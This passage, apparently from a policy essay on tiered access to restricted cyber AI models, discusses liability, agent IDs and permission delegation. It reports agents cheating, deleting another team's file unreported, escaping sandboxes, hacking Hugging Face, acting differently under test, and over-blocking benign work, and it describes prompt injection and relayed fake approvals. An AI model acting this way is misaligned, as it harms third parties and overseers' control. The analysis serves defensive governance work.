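A negligence rule would fit the bank's case well. The analyst didn't authorize an attack on the supplier, but the bank gave a model that refuses fewer requests to an agent that reads untrusted code. OpenAI had advised customers to check sensitive actions against the approved scope before running them, and the bank apparently didn't. The supplier could argue that a careful bank would have reserved the higher tier for one closely supervised agent.

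The bank might argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would do. Negligence usually covers only foreseeable harm, though Kolt questions whether that limit makes sense for agents whose behavior is so unpredictable. The bank's argument would be weak in the case of the hidden instruction, because prompt injection is a well-known risk. It would be stronger if the model had ignored a clear instruction for no apparent reason.

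Negligence would also require the supplier to prove what the bank did wrong, which is hard because the bank holds the orchestrator's log. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review of this literature, reports that the legal scholar Anat Lior argues instead for strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Lior also accepts that an AI agent can have more than one principal, such as its developer and its deployer, and that they can be jointly liable. Under strict liability, the supplier would still have to show that the bank's agent caused the damage, but it wouldn't need to reconstruct the bank's decisions.

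Kolt calls the difficulty of choosing among these companies a problem of "many hands". The lab trained the model, the bank wrote the orchestrator, and an outside company might supply one of the tools. Each can blame the others or the software. Kolt proposes asking who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The bank was well placed to prevent the harm, since it could have changed the agents' permissions and checked their targets. The lab could also have trained the model to respect the scope of a test, and it knows far more about how the model fails.

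Applying the existing rules to AI unchanged could reward carelessness. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that principals are less likely to be liable when they have less control over an agent, so companies could protect themselves by controlling their AI less. Another rule requires more care from agents with special skills, which would hold a model like GPT-6 Cyber to a higher standard than a general-purpose model doing the same job. Kolt worries that this could discourage well-resourced labs from building specialized agents and leave the work to companies that do it less safely.

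### Proposed laws in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies at several points in the supply chain. As Kolt notes, it includes record-keeping and disclosure requirements for some AI providers, and Article 25 places obligations on companies that substantially modify certain AI systems. A company that builds its own security product on a lab's model could therefore take on duties, depending on what the product does and how much it changes the system. Records kept under the Act might help the supplier find out what happened, but the Act mainly sets safety rules and doesn't settle who has to compensate a victim.

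The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have addressed that question more directly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. The debate now also covers harm that agents cause during testing, before their release as products.

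The CLAIM Act, a proposal by US Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

Under the SAFE AI Act, the four stories could have different outcomes. If the model had misunderstood a legitimate task, the supplier could presumably sue OpenAI. If the analyst had ordered the attack, the action would hardly be unintended, so the supplier would have to pursue the analyst or the bank.

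Even when the developer is liable, the customer might end up paying. If the supplier won its case against OpenAI, OpenAI could use the indemnity to recover the money from the bank. Lawmakers who want developers to bear the cost, so that they build safer models, would also have to limit such contracts. Even with the indemnity, the supplier might be better off suing OpenAI, a large company, because OpenAI would then bear the risk that the customer can't pay.

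### Giving each agent an ID

Several researchers have proposed IDs for AI agents so that investigators can trace a harmful request from one company to the next. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it).

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed design, in which each ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session or running agent. The ID contains a unique string and facts about the instance, such as its safety documentation and any earlier incidents. It can also link to the IDs of the agents that created the instance and the agents the instance created.

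Chan and colleagues describe a person who uses an agent to run a phone scam. The agent starts several subagents, perhaps through different AI companies, and each one gives its ID to the phone company before making calls. When victims complain, the police get a subagent's ID from the call records and follow the links back to the first agent. The AI companies' logs then lead them to its user. The researchers admit that the police might reach the same person by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

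In the bank's case, the links would be most useful when the orchestrator and the exploit tester run on different labs' models. If the exploit tester's ID pointed to an orchestrator at Anthropic, OpenAI would know whom to ask. OpenAI's agent paths can't point to an orchestrator at another lab because they describe only the agents inside one request.

The design has to prevent forgery. An attacker might change an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a lab, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can stop much of this, and preventing the last of these attacks requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent writes. None of these measures stops someone from lending an ID to another person. A user can also break the chain by copying text from one agent into another by hand. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against treating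 an ID as conclusive evidence, since a forged or borrowed one could lead investigators to an innocent user.

A deeper objection is that an ID identifies software, which can't pay damages or go to prison. The supplier gains little from learning that instance 4,817 wrote the exploit. Chan and colleagues themselves say that an identifier alone reveals nothing about its user, which they count as a privacy benefit.

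*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when needed, for example in a court case. Others might share the blame with the person or company linked to the agent. If that person is an analyst at a bank, for instance, the analyst's manager and the bank might also be responsible.

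Binding is a problem for people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, and anyone who broke into the intermediary could learn who was behind many agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded in its November update that agent identity schemes were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

Trusted-access programs are a good place to try tracing requests because the labs have already verified their customers. OpenAI knows that the bank exists and who its contact is, but it still lacks a reliable link from the bank and its analyst to each agent, including agents that run on another lab's model.

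A verified name doesn't guarantee that anyone can pay. A company can pass an identity check with almost nothing in its bank account, use a thousand agents and close after the first lawsuit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions that an agent could also be linked to an insurance company that has accepted some of the responsibility. If a small security firm with Red approval caused harm, proof of insurance might be worth more to the victim than the firm's uncapped promise to OpenAI. But an insurer would probably refuse to cover an attack that the firm ordered itself.

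## Whether permission should pass down the chain

The bank's exploit tester can use a restricted model because it has a credential from an approved project. Whether the analyst's approval should extend to the tester is a separate question, with four main answers. Permission could pass to every agent in full, or only in part. It could stop at each new party until the lab approves that party too. Or it could attach to an approved purpose, regardless of who makes the request.

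### Passing permission on whole

The simplest view is that agents are the customer's tools. No lab vets the scanner the bank runs on its website, and an orchestrator is a more capable program doing a similar job. The labs' products mostly work this way today, since subagents usually get the access tier of the request, session or workspace they run in. OpenAI's contract also fits this view, because it makes the customer responsible for everything done under the customer's approved credentials.

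The best argument for letting permission pass down the chain is that one agent could do the whole job alone. An orchestrator with Red access can read the code, write the exploit and draft the report in a single long session. If it splits the work among three subagents with the same access, the bank gains speed but no new ability. A rule against passing access on might only push the bank toward using one agent that has every permission at once.

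That argument works only if the orchestrator needs Red, and in the bank's case only the exploit tester does. Volume also matters, because a lab that approves 12 analysts probably expects about as much work as 12 people can do, and a thousand subagents could attempt far more in a day. Unlike a scanner, an agent may also change its plan because of something it reads.

### Passing it on in part

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, take the second view. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. They define delegation as more than splitting up a task, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. How much freedom and oversight an agent gets should depend on the task, and they list 11 characteristics to consider. Three of them separate the bank's subagents quite well:

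| | Code reader | Exploit tester | Report writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the work? | Yes, reading changes nothing | Not if the exploit leaks or hits a live system | Yes, until the report leaves the bank |
| How easily can someone check it? | Not easily, since a missed flaw leaves no trace | Easily, since the exploit works or fails | Fairly easily, by reading the report |
| How much context does it need? | The application's code | One suspected flaw and one test system | The findings |

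The exploit tester needs the most dangerous permission but the least context, and its results are easy to check. The bank can therefore give it a powerful model and confine it tightly.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, presumably points where someone has to accept responsibility before the work continues. They also worry about long chains of agents. People who accept an authority will follow a certain range of its orders without thinking, and management researchers call this range the zone of indifference. An AI model's zone covers any request that doesn't trigger its safeguards, so if one agent passes a slightly wrong instruction to a second, and the second passes it to a third, each may act as an "unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that question an ambiguous request or ask a human about it, even when it looks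 technically safe.

One part of their advice seems to conflict with this. They recommend "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning a bigger gap in authority between whoever gives the order and whoever carries it out. But they also explain that steep gradients cause accidents in aviation and medicine because junior staff don't speak up, and that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge an order for similar reasons. An exploit tester with very little authority would be safer in most respects, but it might be less likely to object when the orchestrator names the wrong server.

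The larger difficulty is deciding how much permission each task needs. A limit on how helpful a model may be is harder to write down than a limit on which files and servers it can use.

### Approving each new party

The labs already take the third view toward other companies. OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from giving outsiders access, and Anthropic requires a second application before a company can serve its own clients.

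The argument against passing permission down the chain is that trust weakens with each hand-over. A lab checks a bank by its own standards, but the bank chooses its suppliers by standards the lab has never seen. Suppose each party picks a trustworthy successor 95% of the time. After four hand-overs, the chance that everyone in the chain is trustworthy is about 81%. The reported leak of Mythos through a contractor's employee is the kind of failure this view predicts.

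Vetting each agent separately is hard because Anthropic's fastest target for a decision is two days, and an agent that reads code may exist for only 15 minutes. A lab would have to vet a kind of agent in advance instead, by examining its model, instructions, tools and limits, and then let the customer start as many copies as it needs. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue approvals provide part of what this would require, since they can name a service and apply only to a particular project, model and product surface. Google is better placed with CodeMender because it wrote the agent. But a bank might change its orchestrator's instructions every week, and each change could outdate the lab's examination.

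### Approving a purpose

The fourth view is based on the fact that harm depends on the action and the system it targets. Confirming a flaw in the bank's own application is fine whether the request comes from an analyst, a script or another company's agent, but breaking into a supplier is wrong even if the bank's most trusted analyst asks for it.

Anthropic's Claude Security already works partly like this. Only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but its capabilities power Claude Security, which is available to every Claude Enterprise customer, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A customer that has never applied for access to Mythos can therefore benefit from it through a product designed for security work.

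Surapani and colleagues want systems to decide permission at each tool call instead of granting broad trust at the start. In their view, an agent needs a valid credential, and the right person must also have authorized the particular action, within the scope of the task.

Muruaga turns a purpose into something a program can check. Before the agents start, whoever opens the session writes down the objective, the resources and types of action it may involve, and the resources that are always off limits. This statement can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them. This check stopped most of the destruction and manipulation attacks in the AgentDojo tests.

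Anyone can falsely claim a good purpose. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were doing defensive tests. A lab could ask the customer to prove that it controls the target, perhaps by placing a code on the server, as companies that issue website certificates require. This would work for many servers but not for source code, because a thief can have an exact copy of someone else's program.

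### What a relayed approval is worth

Whichever view a lab takes, other AIs will tell its models that a human has approved something. Suppose the exploit tester stops before touching the live payment system. The orchestrator replies that the analyst has said yes, but the exploit tester can't see the analyst to confirm this.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers, users and others, and that each instruction has a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to use these levels to decide which apply.

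It seems to follow that a report of an approval should have only the authority of the message that contains it, so an orchestrator shouldn't gain the analyst's authority by mentioning the analyst. But if the bank's software delivers the orchestrator's messages where a user's messages normally go, the exploit tester may treat the orchestrator as its user, and the reported approval as an ordinary instruction from someone entitled to give one.

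The chain of command also covers vague instructions, especially when the model is working as an agent. OpenAI expects the model to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. A reply like "go ahead" therefore leaves a lot to the exploit tester's judgment, including which server to test and how hard to test it.

The Muruaga design requires a separate approval token for any high-impact action, and a gateway checks the token before the action runs, so authorization doesn't depend on the model's judgment at all. Instructions in ordinary language never count as authorization, wherever they come from. Telling an agent to "always ask before deleting" isn't equivalent, because the agent might ignore the instruction or an attacker might override it.

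The bank's safest arrangement is probably to send the exploit tester's question directly to the analyst and the analyst's answer directly to the gateway. The approval should name one action, one target and a time limit. Otherwise, the orchestrator might reuse the approval for something else, or leave out a condition when passing it on. For example, if the analyst approved a test between two and four in the morning, the orchestrator might truthfully report only that the analyst approved a test, and the exploit tester might then take down the payment system at noon.

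### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. When a user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the records, even though the user had no permission to touch that file. Hardy called this kind of program a confused deputy.

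An AI agent is easier to confuse than the compiler, which took only a file name from its user, because an agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a version of Hardy's problem, in which text from a file or website is acted on with the authority of the person who started the job. They recommend keeping one record of who passed permission to whom and another of where each piece of text came from. If the exploit tester attacks a supplier because of a comment hidden in the code, the permission record will look normal, and only the text record will show that the instruction came from a file.

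The objection is strongest against passing permission on in full, because every subagent then has full authority. Approving each agent separately barely helps, since an approved agent can read the same poisoned file. Passing on only part of the permission limits what a confused agent can do. A declared purpose can stop it from acting outside the job, provided someone sets that purpose before the agent reads anything untrusted.

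Supporters of passing permission whole can reply that criminals trick employees too, and companies don't respond by taking away everyone's access. Models are also fairly hard to trick on any single attempt. In a November 2026 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people made about 5.7 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and about 2.8% succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests cover both hidden instructions and direct attempts by users, so these rates aren't specific to confused deputies.

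At a rate of 0.3%, about three in every thousand attempts still succeed, and an attacker can automate the attempts. The comparison with employees also fails at scale. A fraudulent email might fool one analyst out of 12, but a comment that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many of the others that read it.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose the bank has approved the code reader to read confidential code, the exploit tester to write an exploit for the test system, and the report writer to email the outside reporting company. If findings pass from one agent to the next without a check, the report writer could email that company a working exploit and the code it attacks.

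Giving each agent less permission doesn't prevent harm that comes from combining the agents' work. It can even hide the harm, because each agent's smaller share of the work looks more innocent. Separate approval may make things worse by spreading the steps over several companies, none of which sees the whole job. Passing the full permission down the chain has an advantage here, because the lab at least sees all the requests to its model in one customer's account.

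The usual reply is to list forbidden combinations, as Muruaga does. That software can handle sequences longer than two actions, so the bank could allow any two of the three steps above but block all three together. An attacker can still split the steps between sessions. One job could describe a flaw on Monday, and another could write a "training exercise" about it on Thursday.

Approving a purpose has the same gap, since both jobs have an acceptable purpose. Surapani and colleagues found that the field's two biggest unsolved problems were limiting combined actions and enforcing permissions while an agent is running. This objection counts against all four views to some extent, and any lab that lets agents use a restricted model still needs to monitor for patterns across many requests.

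### How orchestrators behave

A lab can know a lot about the bank's analysts without knowing how their orchestrator behaves when a job gets difficult. Several recent tests offer some evidence on this.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and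 finished without reporting it.

The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The last two columns below show the chance that at least one subagent cheats, assuming each subagent does one job like those in the test and the jobs don't affect each other.

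| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one of 10 subagents | At least one of 100 subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | Over 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Even the best model would probably cheat somewhere in a job with 100 subagents. The bottom row matters for tiered access because Google's Fairwind partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The Cyber version could behave differently from the model in that row, so a partner would want to see the same test run on it before letting it direct other agents.

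Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than hacking a supplier, but an agent that tries to cheat can end up breaking into another company's systems. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents apparently weren't following a human attacker's orders, so vetting the people who ran the test wouldn't have prevented the hack.

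Anthropic's sandbox tests come closer to measuring what a lab needs to know. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

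Mythos 5 came out in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. A customer that used both may have kept the same staff and approval throughout, while its agents' tendency to leave the sandbox fell by about 92%. A later version could also get worse. A lab that takes conduct seriously therefore has to test every new version of an agent's model, however well it knows the customer.

The 3.1% may not hold in real work, because Mythos 5.2 often recognizes tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of automated audits in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, as cheema points out.

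UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, defines cheating in a way that would suit access programs well. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Nobody specifically prompts it to cheat. An AI monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the results as minimums.

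None of these tests directly measures how an orchestrator handles permission, such as whether it gives subagents more than they need or invents an approval to get past an obstacle. A lab could test this fairly easily by giving an orchestrator a job that it can finish quickly only by passing on access it was told not to share, and counting how often it shares that access.

A vetted customer is responsible for its orchestrator, so it has a reason to choose a good one. This is the best reply to the objection, but until recently customers had little independent evidence on which to base that choice. A lab could also set its own standard and let only orchestrators with low cheating rates direct a restricted model. It would then be judging its competitors' models, so it should probably rely on an outside tester.

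### What strict rules cost defenders

Every limit described so far will sometimes stop honest work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give an unusually clear measure of this because they are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents work on the command line. The gap came from cybersecurity safeguards that affected tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

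Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Its classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

Wrongful blocks disrupt automated work more than a person's because automated work takes so many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the code reader's requests, a job of 200 requests has only a 13% chance of finishing without a block. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the chance rises to 82%.

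Passing down only part of the permission could leave the code reader with too little access. It seems to need only the ordinary tier, but it reads security code all day, and that is the sort of text that triggers classifiers. The bank might do better to give the code reader a middle tier such as Daybreak Blue, on a model that Blue covers, and keep Red for the exploit tester.

Strict safeguards might make an agent easier to attack. The blogger paddo writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests was on the weaker fallback model. If a suspicious comment in the code triggers the fallback, a less resistant model would then process the attacker's text. One blogger's reading of a system card isn't strong evidence, but labs could easily check this by testing the main model and the fallback together.

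Requiring human approval can overload the people who give it. If each of the bank's 84 agents pauses for approval twice an hour, the 12 analysts get 168 questions an hour, and each analyst has to answer one about every four minutes. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise properly. They say companies need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee before tiredness causes too many errors. Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of questions.

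Some restrictions hinder legitimate work much more than others. Limiting the exploit tester to one approved test system hardly affects an honest tester, who had no business on any other. Blocking certain kinds of text does far more harm, because attackers and defenders write much of the same text. Limits on actions also hinder legitimate work, since agents completed fewer legitimate tasks under Muruaga's rules. Small firms would have more trouble with these limits than the bank, because they may not have the staff to build a gateway and would have to choose between giving every agent full access and doing the work by hand.

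### Three kinds of caller

The four views lead to quite different results for the bank's own subagent, an orchestrator from another lab, and a client's agent that orders work from a managed service.

| | The bank's own subagent | Another lab's orchestrator | A client's agent using a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission passes whole** | Gets everything the analyst has | Gets the same, as another of the bank's tools | Could direct the provider's restricted model |
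| **Permission passes in part** | Gets the higher tier only if its job needs it | Can order a limited test but can't write the prompts | Can order work within limits the client has set |
| **Each party needs approval** | Works only after the lab approves its design | Works only after the lab approves its model and software | Gets finished work from an approved provider |
| **Approval follows the purpose** | Can test the approved application | Can do the same | Can order a test of any system the client proves it controls |

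Passing permission in part is the best choice for the bank's own subagent. The bank already answers for the subagent, so a separate approval from the lab would add delay without adding anyone to hold responsible. Passing permission whole can be reasonable for a group of agents doing the same job. For example, if the orchestrator starts three exploit testers on one isolated test system, they may all need Red. The code reader and report writer don't need it, and both handle text that an attacker could have influenced.

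An orchestrator from another lab might also be the bank's tool, but the lab with the restricted model knows much less about it. If the bank uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to direct GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI sees the instructions but not the reasoning behind them. Gemini 3.8 Flash also comes from the model family with the worst cheating score in Gray Swan's test. The bank should let the orchestrator fill in only a fixed form naming an approved test system and a suspected flaw, so that the orchestrator's honesty matters less.

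Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way to adjust this. An agent can do a job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. These choices differ in cost and level of confidence. A lab could likewise let a well-tested orchestrator write its own prompts for the restricted model and limit an unknown one to the form. The lab would then be approving the orchestrator after all, but only once for each version.

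The client's agent shouldn't get any access to the model. If the provider's full permission passed to the agent, software from a company the lab has never examined could direct a restricted model, and the client might hire the provider just to get that access. Labs avoid this under their existing rules by approving the provider and letting the client receive only finished work.

The provider still has to check the purpose of each order. An agent that says its company has approved a test is only relaying that approval. Besides confirming the scope with a person at the client company, the provider could ask the company to prove that it controls the target, at least for the first test of each system.
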